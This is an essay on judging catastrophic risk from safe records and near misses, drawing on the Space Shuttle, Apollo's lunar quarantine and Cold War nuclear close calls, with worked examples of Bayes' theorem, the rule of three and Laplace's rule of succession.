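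Later work suggests that even the engineers were too optimistic about the early flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's most recent risk model, which drew on thirty years of flights, to estimate the risk at various points in the programme. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, give her result for the first flight as 1 in 12. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, relays a newspaper's account of an internal NASA study that put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights. Both figures are estimates from models built with hindsight, so the difference between them hardly matters. Each is several times the 1.5% average and roughly ten thousand times management's figure.

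Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers, and then fell sharply after each accident had revealed them. Engineers often expect a machine to become safer more steadily with use. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. But the chance of losing the crew rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank, because more foam came off and hit the spacecraft.

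Jones thinks NASA's fundamental mistake was to abandon risk assessment during Apollo, since designers who had known how dangerous the Shuttle was would have built it differently. He may be right about the design, but Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed assessment just before Challenger's last flight would have found only about a fifth of the true risk, because it would have missed or underrated the two faults that later destroyed Challenger and Columbia. Such an assessment would still have improved on the official figure, which was absurdly low.

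The early Shuttle is therefore a poor precedent for knowingly accepting a risk of 1% or more. By the later estimates, its crews faced a risk of around 10%, but the managers who approved the flights thought there was almost no risk.

### How damage came to look normal

Challenger was destroyed by a fault in its O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the joints of its solid-fuel boosters. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some O-rings and blown past others. The design did not allow for any erosion, but officials took the Shuttles' repeated returns as evidence that the seals were safe.

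On one flight, Feynman wrote, the erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, engineers had to cut one full radius into a ring before it failed, so officials concluded they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. An engineer would say the design had failed, even though the bridge was still standing.

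Officials also had a mathematical model that predicted the erosion, but it was only a curve fitted to data, and some of the data points were at twice the value it predicted. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight and joint to joint, so nobody could rule out that the next case would be three times worse. Feynman compared taking comfort from earlier safe flights to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

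He saw the same thing in the main engines. The aviation authorities counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When cracks turned up in the Shuttle's blades, NASA limited running time to the point at which the earliest known crack had appeared. Later tests found cracks even earlier. NASA then argued that only a complete fracture was a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. (Feynman found no such slide in the Shuttle's flight software. Its testers worked independently of its programmers, tried to break it, and treated every error they found as serious.)

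Flight reviews, he noted, often accepted a risk because an earlier flight had run it without failure. This is the precedent argument applied within a single programme. It failed for Challenger even though the 24 safe flights before it were as similar as could reasonably be expected, with the same design, organisation and kind of mission. Those flights were much weaker evidence of safety than the managers thought. One difference was that Challenger launched in much colder weather than any previous Shuttle, which its engineers had warned was dangerous.

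The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. An organisation sees a warning sign, survives it, and gradually treats it as routine. As Jones describes her findings, Vaughan decided that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, rather than breaking them under pressure to launch as she had first supposed. They assessed the O-ring problem through the standard procedure, classified it as an acceptable risk and signed formal waivers. The procedure also required hard data to stop a launch, so engineers who could not prove that the cold was dangerous lost the argument.

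The same thing happened with foam insulation, which had been breaking off the fuel tank and hitting Shuttles for years, yet the Shuttles had landed safely. In 2003 one piece broke open the heat shield on Columbia's left wing, and hot gas got in during re-entry. The accident board, with Vaughan's help, concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational problems behind the Challenger accident.

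Jones argues that this explanation puts too little blame on the designers. Apollo's crew sat on top of the rocket, behind a tough heat shield, and had an escape system, whereas the Shuttle's crew sat beside the rockets, behind fragile tiles, with no way to escape. He thinks better management might have postponed an accident, but the design made accidents inevitable. Hamlin found that the risk fell by almost a factor of ten over the programme, which suggests that many of the dangers could be fixed. But NASA made the largest improvements by changing the hardware, which supports Jones's view that the design was at fault.

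### Germs from the Moon

In 1960 and 1962, the Space Science Board of the National Academy of Sciences advised precautions against lunar organisms, and the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that microbes from the Moon might multiply explosively on Earth. According to Carter's *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (2001), NASA took little notice until Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked about the danger at a budget hearing in 1963.

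In July 1964 the Board brought together officials from NASA, the Public Health Service, the Department of Agriculture and other agencies. They agreed that nobody could rationally rule out life on the Moon. A lunar organism might kill life on Earth directly or outgrow it, as crabgrass takes over a lawn. They added that failing to find organisms would never prove there were none. One reader in Houston pencilled "Like witches" beside that sentence, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, NASA's history of the lunar missions.

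The officials recommended isolating the spacecraft, samples and astronauts as soon as they returned. The astronauts would stay isolated for at least three weeks while biologists tested the rocks. According to the Deccan Herald, the scientists at the meeting expected the quarantine to fail eventually. It could still slow a microbe's escape, perhaps for long enough to find a countermeasure.

NASA's own specialists were unconvinced. At a meeting in Houston in September 1965, the geologist Elbert King argued that the lunar surface had to be sterile because it had no air or water and was exposed to intense ultraviolet light, particles from the Sun and extreme changes of temperature. James Goddard, who headed the Communicable Disease Center in Atlanta, asked whether anyone could be certain that nothing survived in some sheltered spot. When no one could, he insisted on a strict quarantine, even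 at a cost of $50 million. His colleagues warned that immigration officers would otherwise refuse to let the astronauts into the country.

A month later an engineering manager, Owen Maynard, told his staff to stop assuming that weight, cost and schedule ruled out changes, and to assume instead that NASA was "morally obligated to prevent any possible contamination of the earth". The first plan was to never expose the inside of the capsule to the Earth's atmosphere.

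By 1969 NASA had given up that plan, partly because the hot capsule would have been uncomfortable. Deke Slayton, who was in charge of the astronauts, also refused any procedure that put them in more danger. His recovery team said the capsule was too heavy to lift out of the sea with the crew inside. Filters on its vents would have let carbon dioxide build up to dangerous levels, and the heat would have become intolerable within about ten minutes. The team also remembered that Gus Grissom had nearly drowned when his Mercury capsule sank.

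Wolf Vishniac, who represented the Academy on the committee overseeing the quarantine, replied that opening the capsule at sea made all the other precautions pointless. Under a 1967 agreement, the committee's regulators could not interfere with the lunar programme without a unanimous recommendation, which NASA, as a member, could block. The chairman, David Sencer, protested in writing that the plan violated containment, then accepted the "theoretical risk" on condition that the crew kept the cabin clean. Carter thinks Sencer did not want to be remembered as the man who stopped America from reaching the Moon on time.

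The astronauts vacuumed up lunar dust on the way home, and filters cleaned the cabin air. After splashdown, swimmers threw isolation suits into the capsule and sprayed the hatch with disinfectant. The astronauts later found salt water in the suits, so the suits had probably leaked. The capsule had already vented its air on the way down.

### Inside the receiving laboratory

The Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston was supposed to contain whatever the astronauts brought back. It had to keep the rocks from being contaminated and protect the Earth from anything harmful in them, and the geologists and biologists who shared it fought over which task came first. In December 1968 an inspection found 140 deficiencies. In a full rehearsal the following March, each of its laboratories had at least one break in containment.

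John Hodge, who had led the inspection, suggested testing the laboratory with Q fever, which disables people for several days but seldom kills them. NASA refused, and even the quarantine committee advised against it, because a leak might have made much of Houston ill. So nobody tested the laboratory with a live organism. Officials signed the last certificate of readiness less than 24 hours before Apollo 11 splashed down.

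Carter writes that the laboratory then worked well as a containment facility, although two breaches sent six of its workers into quarantine. Dagomar Degroot (2023) is much harsher in *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes*. According to the Deccan Herald, his archival research found that glove boxes and sterilising equipment cracked, leaked or flooded, and that 24 workers were exposed to lunar material in the weeks after the crew returned. The emergency plans for a fire or a serious illness also involved breaking isolation. The two counts are hard to reconcile, but even six exposures show that the barrier leaked.

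Degroot concludes that the quarantine looked successful "only because it was not needed". He argues that NASA put likely dangers to its astronauts ahead of an unlikely danger to everybody else, knew that its quarantine would probably fail, and told the public otherwise. John Rummel, a former planetary protection officer at NASA, said "we would have been toast" if the capsule had carried organisms able to reproduce in the ocean.

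### Was the risk negligible?

Many people at NASA thought the quarantine was a waste of time. Chris Kraft, who ran flight operations, later called it "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory" and blamed a few scientists for raising a false alarm. Tests on the rocks found nothing harmful, and NASA dropped the quarantine for crews after Apollo 14.

King's argument about the surface was strong, and an organism that had evolved without animals to infect might well have been unable to infect people. But nobody could turn the argument into a worst-case calculation, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had done for the ignition of the atmosphere. No biologist could describe the most dangerous possible microbe, or say how sheltered a crack in a rock had to be for a microbe to survive there.

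The Apollo 12 crew brought back a camera from Surveyor 3, a robotic lander that had reached the Moon in 1967. Scientists found living bacteria from Earth inside it and concluded that the bacteria had survived for years on the Moon. The bacteria may instead have got in during testing, which would suggest that the laboratory's precautions against contamination had failed.

In March 1966 George Mueller, the head of NASA's Office of Manned Space Flight, told Congress that the chance of bringing back deadly material was "one in a hundred million". At a later hearing that year he said it was one in a billion, which he called the biological community's best estimate. He showed no calculation for either figure, and nothing seems to have happened between the hearings to justify the change. Mueller was asking for money at the time, so he needed a risk small enough for Apollo to fly but large enough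 to justify funding a laboratory.

A one in a billion chance of killing everyone alive in 1969, about 3.6 billion people, comes to 3.6 expected deaths, compared with 0.3 for a 1 in 10 chance of losing a crew of three. Mueller's one in a billion figure was for the return of deadly material, which would still have had to escape and spread, so the expected deaths would have been lower than 3.6. Even so, his figure alone is not enough to show that NASA was right to put its astronauts first.

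NASA was willing to use numerical limits for the risk of contaminating other planets. NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015) lists limits on the probability that spacecraft would contaminate a planet, divided among the spacefaring nations. There seems to have been no comparable limit for contaminating the Earth with lunar organisms.

Ray, in *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11*, draws a more favorable lesson, that a government spent millions to guard against a global danger nobody had shown to exist. NASA's choices are also less inconsistent than they look, since an agency may reasonably spend money on a very unlikely danger and still refuse to risk drowning three astronauts over it. But as Vishniac pointed out, a quarantine that begins by opening the hatch provides very little safety for the money. Kraft was probably right about the Moon, but NASA's managers acted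 without any demonstration that the risk was negligible.

### Samples from Mars

King's argument that the surface is sterile is weaker for Mars, which is much more likely than the Moon to have life. American, European and Chinese space agencies have all worked on missions to bring Martian samples to Earth. In 2023 NASA expected its samples to arrive in the 2030s. Nick Benardini, the agency's planetary protection officer, told reporters that NASA was building in protections from the start, working on a laboratory and planning to be honest with the public.

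Starting early would avoid one of Apollo's mistakes. Mueller admitted in 1966 that NASA should have seen the need for a receiving laboratory in 1961 but did not until 1964, which left little time to build and test it. A robotic mission would also avoid the dispute over the hatch, because the capsule would have no crew who needed air.

A recent proposal would keep the samples away from Earth at first. Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* reports that a former Pentagon strategist and a biologist who specialises in invasive species are urging NASA to build a "lunar biocontainment facility". According to EarthSky, scientists would hold any unknown organism on the Moon until they could tell whether it was dangerous.

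A leak from a laboratory on the Moon would expose only the people working there, rather than a city like Houston. Escape to Earth would therefore be much less likely, as long as nobody left in a hurry. But if a member of the staff fell seriously ill, NASA would again face Slayton's choice between helping a sick astronaut and protecting the Earth. Robots would avoid this problem, but they would have to do the kind of delicate work that went wrong so often in Houston.

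### Who had agreed to the risk

The loss of a crew is the only one of these dangers with a documented probability of a few per cent. The best figures are 1.5% for the whole Shuttle programme and about 3% for the Artemis threshold, and hindsight puts Apollo and the early Shuttle nearer 10%. Astronauts volunteered for all of these flights, but how far they consented to the risk depends on what they knew, and NASA had stopped calculating Apollo's odds and quoted 1 in 100,000 for the Shuttle. Feynman thought that management, by quoting that figure, had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly on the Shuttle as if it were an airliner. They included Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher who died on Challenger, though he suspected she understood the danger better than the managers did.

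The laboratory's technicians also gave a kind of consent by signing a promise not to break out of quarantine and agreeing that their families would not claim their bodies if they died. Congress paid for the building, and a committee of federal agencies accepted the recovery plan. The National Academies describe a review procedure from the Kennedy years in which the President's science adviser examined an agency's plans and made a recommendation to the President. The adviser could ask international scientific bodies for their views but did not have to. Nobody had consulted the people outside the United States, who made up most of those a lunar disease could have reached.

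## What a clean record and near misses show about a probability

Neither Trinity nor Apollo caused a global catastrophe, and most space crews came home. How strongly these outcomes suggest that the danger was small depends on how likely they would have been if the danger had been large, but people who make the precedent argument often treat them as proof.

### One safe outcome

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a credence when new evidence arrives, makes this exact. Suppose a person is torn between two hypotheses about a project: that it has a 3% risk of catastrophe, or that it has none. The person gives each a credence of 50%. The project then goes ahead and ends safely. A safe ending had a probability of 97% if the risk was 3%, and 100% if there was no risk. By the theorem, the new credence in the 3% risk is

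P(3% risk | safe) = (0.5 × 0.97) ÷ (0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.485 ÷ 0.985 ≈ 0.492

So the credence falls from 50% to about 49.2%. It hardly moves, because a safe ending was what the person expected on either hypothesis.

Each further safe outcome multiplies the odds by another 0.97. The table shows how much credence someone would still have in each risk after a run of safe outcomes, if they started with 50% credence in that risk and 50% in no risk at all.

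| Risk per trial | After 1 safe outcome | After 5 | After 24 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 3% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 10% | 47% | 37% | 7% | 0.003% |
| 3% | 49.2% | 46% | 32% | 5% |
| 3 in a million | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A few safe outcomes are therefore good evidence against a risk of about one in two, but poor evidence against a risk of a few per cent. Even a hundred safe outcomes are almost no evidence against a risk as small as Compton's.

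The same arithmetic applies to a list of different projects. If five independent projects each had a 3% risk of catastrophe, the chance that all five would end safely is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. Five alarming technologies that caused no catastrophe are therefore what we would usually see even if each had carried a 3% risk. At least one catastrophe would become more likely than not only with 23 or more such projects.

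This reasoning suits a rocket launch, which can go well one day and badly the next, but an explosion of 20 kilotons, like the Trinity test, either can ignite the air or can't. A physicist with a 3% credence in ignition would have been 97% sure that it was impossible, and after the test could have lowered the 3% to zero for bombs of that size, although the inference is complicated by the fact that nobody would have survived to observe the other result. The safe test still would not show that 3% had been unreasonable beforehand, because anyone who gives 3% to each of a hundred unrelated dangers should expect about 97 of them not to exist.

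### The rule of three

Statisticians have a shortcut for putting an upper limit on the probability of a failure after a long run of trials without one. If none of *n* patients has suffered a particular harm, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/*n*. The rule comes from *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*, a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder in a medical journal, recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that an operation is safe because none of their patients has been harmed yet.

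The 3 comes from asking how large the risk could be before a clean record became surprising. If each trial has a risk *p*, the chance of *n* safe trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. When *pn* is 3, that chance is e^(−3), or about 5%. Under the rule, any larger risk counts as implausible.

Cook (2010) applies the rule to proofreading in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*. A reader who finds no typing errors in 20 pages can put the chance of an error on any page below 15%. After 200 clean pages the limit drops to 1.5%, and more clean pages would lower it further but never to zero.

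Ruling out a small risk takes many trials. The limit falls below 1% after about 300 trials without a failure, but getting it below Compton's three in a million takes a million. Governments have set off roughly 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. If those were the only evidence about whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, the limit would be about 0.6% per explosion, 2,000 times Compton's figure, so nearly all the confidence that this can't happen comes from the physics.

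The rule holds only if every trial has the same probability of failure, the trials are independent, and somebody would notice a failure. The six Apollo landings were not independent tests for lunar germs. All six crews went to the same Moon, so if the dust was sterile at one site, it was probably sterile at the others, and the six missions are closer to one trial than to six.

### Laplace's rule of succession

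The rule of three gives an upper limit, which is not the same as a best estimate. For an estimate, one can use a formula that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in the eighteenth century. Laplace supposed that before any trials, every value of the risk from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* trials with *f* failures, Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the next trial will fail as

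(*f* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

With no failures, that is 1/(*n* + 2). In effect the formula adds two imaginary trials to the record, one safe and one not.

Laplace illustrated the rule of succession with the sunrise. Taking history to go back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the Sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds were far better for anyone who understood why it rises. The same caution applies to Trinity. After one safe test, the rule puts the chance that the next one will ignite the atmosphere at one in three. Nobody at Los Alamos would have accepted that figure, because the rule assumes that every level of risk is equally likely before any test, which ignores what Bethe knew about nitrogen.

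### The 24 flights before Challenger

By the rule of three, the Shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger put an upper limit of about 12.5% on the risk per flight (11.7% by exact calculation). By the rule of succession, the chance of losing the next flight was 1 in 26, or 3.8%. The record was therefore far too short to support management's figure of 1 in 100,000, which would have required about 300,000 safe flights.

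The shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident were weak evidence about whether management or the working engineers had estimated the risk correctly. Suppose an outsider gave equal credence to management's figure of 1 in 100,000 and the engineers' figure of 1 in 100. The chance of 24 safe flights was almost 100% on management's figure and 79% on the engineers', so after the 24th landing the outsider should have favoured management by about 56% to 44%. Then Challenger broke up, which was a thousand times more likely if the engineers were right. The outsider should now have favoured the engineers by nearly 800 to 1. When the dispute is between a small risk and a minute one, a failure is far stronger evidence than a success, so people who wait for the record to settle the question are likely to learn the answer from an accident.

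Anyone who needed an estimate before the accident could have done better than either rule. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, compare the rule of three with Bayesian methods that start from different assumptions. They find that assumptions meant to express ignorance can give conflicting estimates. For the Shuttle's 24 flights without a failure, for instance, Laplace's assumption gives 3.8%, whereas another standard one, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives 2%.

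Their remedy is to include what people already know in the estimate. Feynman gave a failure rate of 1 in 50 for mature solid-fuel rockets. If that figure counts as much as 50 earlier flights with one failure, a weight chosen here for illustration, then 24 more safe flights bring the estimate to 1 in 74, or 1.4%. This is very close to the 1.5% failure rate over the Shuttle's whole history, though a different weight would have given a different estimate.

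Winkler and colleagues also warn against treating the 95% limit as a cautious estimate. For example, a new operation may have killed none of its first 30 patients, while an old one is known to kill 5%. The limit for the new operation is 10%, so a surgeon who relies on it will stay with the old one. But if similar new techniques usually kill about 1%, that choice will probably lead to more deaths. A decision between two options should be based on how bad each probably is, and the limit only shows how bad one could plausibly be.

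### When each trial goes further than the last

Both rules require repeated trials of the same thing, but trials of dangerous technology have often escalated. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in an essay released on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). A patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against going higher, but the patient is also fine at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient now thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

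Surviving 500 mg shows only that the lethal dose is higher than that. Nobody has yet tried 1,000 mg, so the patient can't treat the three smaller doses as safe trials of it and use the rule of succession to put the risk at one in five. Suppose the doctor initially thought the lethal dose equally likely to fall in any of five ranges: up to 100 mg, 100 to 250, 250 to 500, 500 to 1,000, and above 1,000. The first dose, 100 mg, then has a 20% chance of killing the patient. If the patient survives, four ranges remain, so the chance at 250 mg is 25%. The chance rises to 33% at 500 mg and 50% at 1,000 mg if the patient survives each earlier dose.

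Over the same period, the doctor's confidence that even 1,000 mg is harmless also rises, from 20% to 50%. The patient is right that each safe dose is good news about the drug, but each dose is still more dangerous than the one before. A reader on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, pointed to a paper about the same pattern in fruitless searches, such as waiting for a bus that may have been cancelled. As the wait goes on, the bus becomes less likely to come at all, but it may become more likely to come in the next minute.

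Nuclear testing escalated in this way, so safe tests of fission bombs gave little evidence about the safety of the hydrogen bombs that followed. But a safe step can also make the next one less dangerous. Another reader argued that Russia's nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine had lost force with repetition, so letting Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia was less risky in 2024 than it would have been at the start of the war. In Alexander's story, earlier doses don't make later ones safer unless the patient builds up a tolerance. Whether an escalating series becomes safer or more dangerous depends on the mechanism behind the risk, which can't be inferred from the number of safe steps.

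### When failed warnings should count

Alexander concludes that a warning of the form "this may happen now, because it will happen eventually" has not failed when nothing happens. This must have a limit, because otherwise no number of good outcomes could ever discredit the person giving the warning. One reader asked how high a dose of a drug a patient would have to take, and how many times, before the doctor should admit that it was harmless.

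One reader in the discussion argued that Fidel Castro's survival to 90 was no reason to doubt that he was mortal. Survival to 110 would have been only a slight reason, since a few people do live that long, but survival to 150 would have justified considering other explanations. Another reader supposed that someone is 99% sure an event will happen on one of the next thousand days, with every day equally likely. The first day without the event changes almost nothing. After 990 such days, the person should be about 50% sure, because only ten of the thousand possible days remain.

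Failed warnings therefore count in proportion to how much the forecaster had committed to, and they also count against the forecaster's reliability. Suppose a forecaster is either reliable, so that disaster follows 30% of the warnings, or an alarmist, so that disaster follows 1% of them. A listener who at first thinks the two equally likely should be 41% confident that the forecaster is reliable after one failed warning and only 3% confident after ten, when it would be quite reasonable to stop listening. This is the strongest argument for the view that alarms tend to be exaggerated. It is sound when the warnings come from the same source, concern the same kind of event, and gave it a substantial chance of happening by a certain time.

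The two standard precedents don't fit those conditions well. The warnings about ignition and lunar microbes came from different people and concerned different mechanisms, and the scientists mostly said that a disaster was possible rather than likely. Two warnings from two groups are a very small sample for judging a third group's warning about something else. There would be more reason to doubt the doctor in Alexander's story if a hundred patients had taken 1,000 mg and all of them were well.

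People do not always stop listening to warnings after a false alarm. In July 1996 many residents of South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead, and a few weeks later Hurricane Fran approached. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study in which Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect and did not find one. The unnecessary evacuation for Bertha played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran.

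### What a near miss adds

A clean record may include events that almost became disasters. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance, and excludes disasters that people averted by last-minute heroics. Apollo 13 involved both chance and heroics.

Counting near misses does not by itself raise the estimated risk of disaster. Suppose a machine runs 1,000 times, with 100 close calls and no disaster. By the rule of three, the risk per run is at most about 0.3%. Looking only at the close calls gives the same limit. None of the 100 ended in disaster, so at most about 3% of close calls do, and since one run in ten produces a close call, the risk per run is again at most about 0.3%. The close calls show how often the machine comes near disaster, but their harmless endings are also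 evidence that it is good at avoiding one.

A near miss becomes alarming when people know from the mechanism that a close call has a large chance of ending badly, whatever happened last time, or when they know the event should never have occurred. The first eroded O-ring, for instance, was already strong evidence that the Shuttle's designers had misunderstood the joint.

NASA officials drew the opposite lesson, and experiments suggest that they were not unusual. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which luck prevented a failure. Participants rated the manager lower after a failure, but about as highly after a near miss as after a success.

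In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses change what people do next. Participants received data on the probability of a failure, and some also read about earlier near misses. The comparison group saw the same screen without the last paragraph, according to the paper's supplement. People who had read about the near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they did not necessarily think that the statistical probability had fallen. This counts against the charitable explanation that they were roughly applying Bayes' theorem, because that should have lowered the probability they stated as well.

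Expertise doesn't seem to prevent the problem. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes later work by Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin with members of the public and with specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters. In both groups, participants with a history of escaping flood damage by chance chose less flood insurance than those without such a history, and some chose none. Participants were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane if they had previously stayed and escaped harm.

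How people respond to a near miss depends greatly on how they describe it to themselves. Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people remember as a disaster they avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which they remember as a disaster that almost happened. People can remember the same hurricane either way, and those who think of it as resilient take fewer precautions against the next one. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, written for workplace safety specialists, adds that people who hear about a vulnerable near miss are only about as careful as people who have heard nothing.

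Near misses can make people more cautious, so AIHA goes too far in calling the research "unequivocal" that people find them more reassuring than alarming. *Time-Varying Risk Aversion*, a study that used data from a mobile phone application, found that after a near accident drivers drove about 13 kilometres less and cut their use of highways by 43%. A driver who has just braked hard to avoid a lorry has felt the danger personally. Managers of large projects usually haven't, like an official who reads a flight report and learns only that the spacecraft landed.

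Tinsley observes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses from which organisations could have learned. Both Shuttle accidents did. But this pattern can mislead, because investigators search for earlier warning signs only after something has gone wrong. Before an accident, a manager sees dozens of anomalies, most of which will never lead to anything, and needs to know which ones, like the O-ring problems, could cause a disaster.

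### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Good outcomes also improve the reputation of the people who took the risk. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested this in five studies in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In one, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated the quality of the thinking behind each of 15 medical decisions, on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

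In one case, a man of 55 with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician went ahead, and the students rated that decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Over seven such pairs, the decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 points higher. The students had all the information that the physician had, so they could learn nothing from the outcome about how well the physician had reasoned.

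Each student saw both versions of every pair, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The two ratings were equal in 46% of comparisons, the success scored higher in 44%, and the failure scored higher in 9%. With only 20 students, the size of the effect was also very uncertain. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Even among the 44 people who said that the outcome should not count, the average was 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death.

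The replication used a single medical story, which may partly explain why its effect was so large. Neither experiment included a group that heard nothing about the outcome, so they can't show whether people overrate decisions that turn out well, which is the concern with Trinity and Apollo, or underrate decisions that turn out badly.

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are sometimes informative. Drawing cards from an unknown pack tells someone about the proportion of red ones, but drawing from an ordinary pack doesn't, because the proportion is already known. An outcome can also be evidence of what the decision-maker knew. After a Shuttle accident, they say, it is reasonable to suspect a bad decision until somebody has investigated. Such evidence is less useful when historians have documents, such as Bethe's arguments and the minutes of the quarantine committee, from which they can judge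 whether the people in charge reasoned well.

### The Cold War's clean record

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But many of the people who managed those weapons thought the danger had at times been very high, and the clean record is only weak evidence that they were wrong.

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and considered air strikes and an invasion. After thirteen days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser, recalled that Kennedy later said the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war had seemed between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in 1988 that the risk of nuclear war had been small because both leaders were cautious and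 kept control of the final decision, though he still thought it too large for comfort.

The peaceful ending can't settle whether Kennedy or Bundy was right. Suppose the chance of war was either one in three, Kennedy's lower figure, or one in a hundred, standing in for Bundy's "small". The probability of peace was 67% under the first figure and 99% under the second. A historian who initially thought the two figures equally likely would lower the probability of Kennedy's only from 50% to about 40%.

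Later discoveries about the Cuban missile crisis are better evidence of the risk than its outcome is. On 27 October 1962, a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, killing the pilot, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. The US Navy was dropping practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one crew member, the exhausted captain ordered his men to ready the torpedo, then calmed down and consulted two other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov. Other veterans have disputed parts of this story. Kennedy knew nothing about the torpedo, so his estimate of the chance of war left out one way it could have started.

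Warning systems produced more close calls. In November 1979 a training scenario got into the live computers of the American air defence command, which then displayed a massive Soviet attack. In June 1980 a faulty chip caused further false warnings. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. The American senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the alarms of 1979 and 1980 and counted 3,703 minor ones and 151 serious ones in eighteen months. Four of the serious alarms led to a higher state of alert for bomber crews and missile units.

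Researchers disagree about how many of these were near misses. Patricia Lewis and colleagues at Chatham House, a British research institute, described thirteen cases of near use in *Too Close for Comfort* (2014) and thought that individual judgement had often prevented nuclear use. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais reviewed the known episodes in 2017 and attributed the good record far more to prudence than to luck. Petrov's alarm shows why they can disagree about the same facts. His superiors would have looked for confirmation from ground radar, which would have shown nothing. On Tertrais's view, the system worked. A pessimist would reply that it worked because Petrov in particular was on duty, and that his superiors might not have waited for confirmation in a year when Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack.

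Counting the alarms won't show which of these views is right. If all 151 serious alarms were equally dangerous, the rule of three would cap the chance of war at 2% for each. At about a hundred alarms a year, that would allow two accidental wars annually, which is too high a limit to be useful. Counting the years is more helpful. Both superpowers have had nuclear weapons since 1949. By the rule of three, 77 years without a nuclear war limit the average risk to about 4% a year, and by the rule of succession the estimate is 1.3%. A constant risk of 10% a year is practically ruled out, because the chance of getting through 77 years would be about 1 in 3,000. At 1% a year, the chance would be 46%. These figures ignore the possibility that a war would have left nobody alive to make these estimates. The years also weren't repeats of the same trial, because after the Cuban crisis the two governments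 set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow that they could use in the next crisis.

In 2008 Martin Hellman, an American cryptographer, tried to estimate the chance of a full-scale nuclear war, which has never happened, by breaking the path to one into steps. He counted three events in 50 years that could have set off a crisis like the Cuban one, or 6% a year, and judged that one of the three had done so. He then assumed a 10 to 50% chance that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for the chance that its use would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying the four numbers gives between 0.02% and 0.5% a year for this one route to war. Even at the top of that range, the chance of 77 years without such a war is 68%.

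Hellman could take his first two numbers from history, though the record is thin. The other two are subjective probabilities, and he, Kennedy, Bundy and Tertrais would disagree about them. Nobody can count how often the use of one nuclear weapon in a superpower crisis leads to full-scale war, because nobody has ever used one in such a crisis.

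## When a catastrophe would leave no one to record it

The rule of three and Laplace's rule only work if somebody would notice a failure. People noticed when Challenger broke up, but atmospheric ignition would have killed everyone who could have recorded it. Anyone who looks back on a risk of human extinction will therefore find that humanity survived, whether the chance of extinction was one in a million or nine in ten. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because some outcomes would leave no one to observe them.

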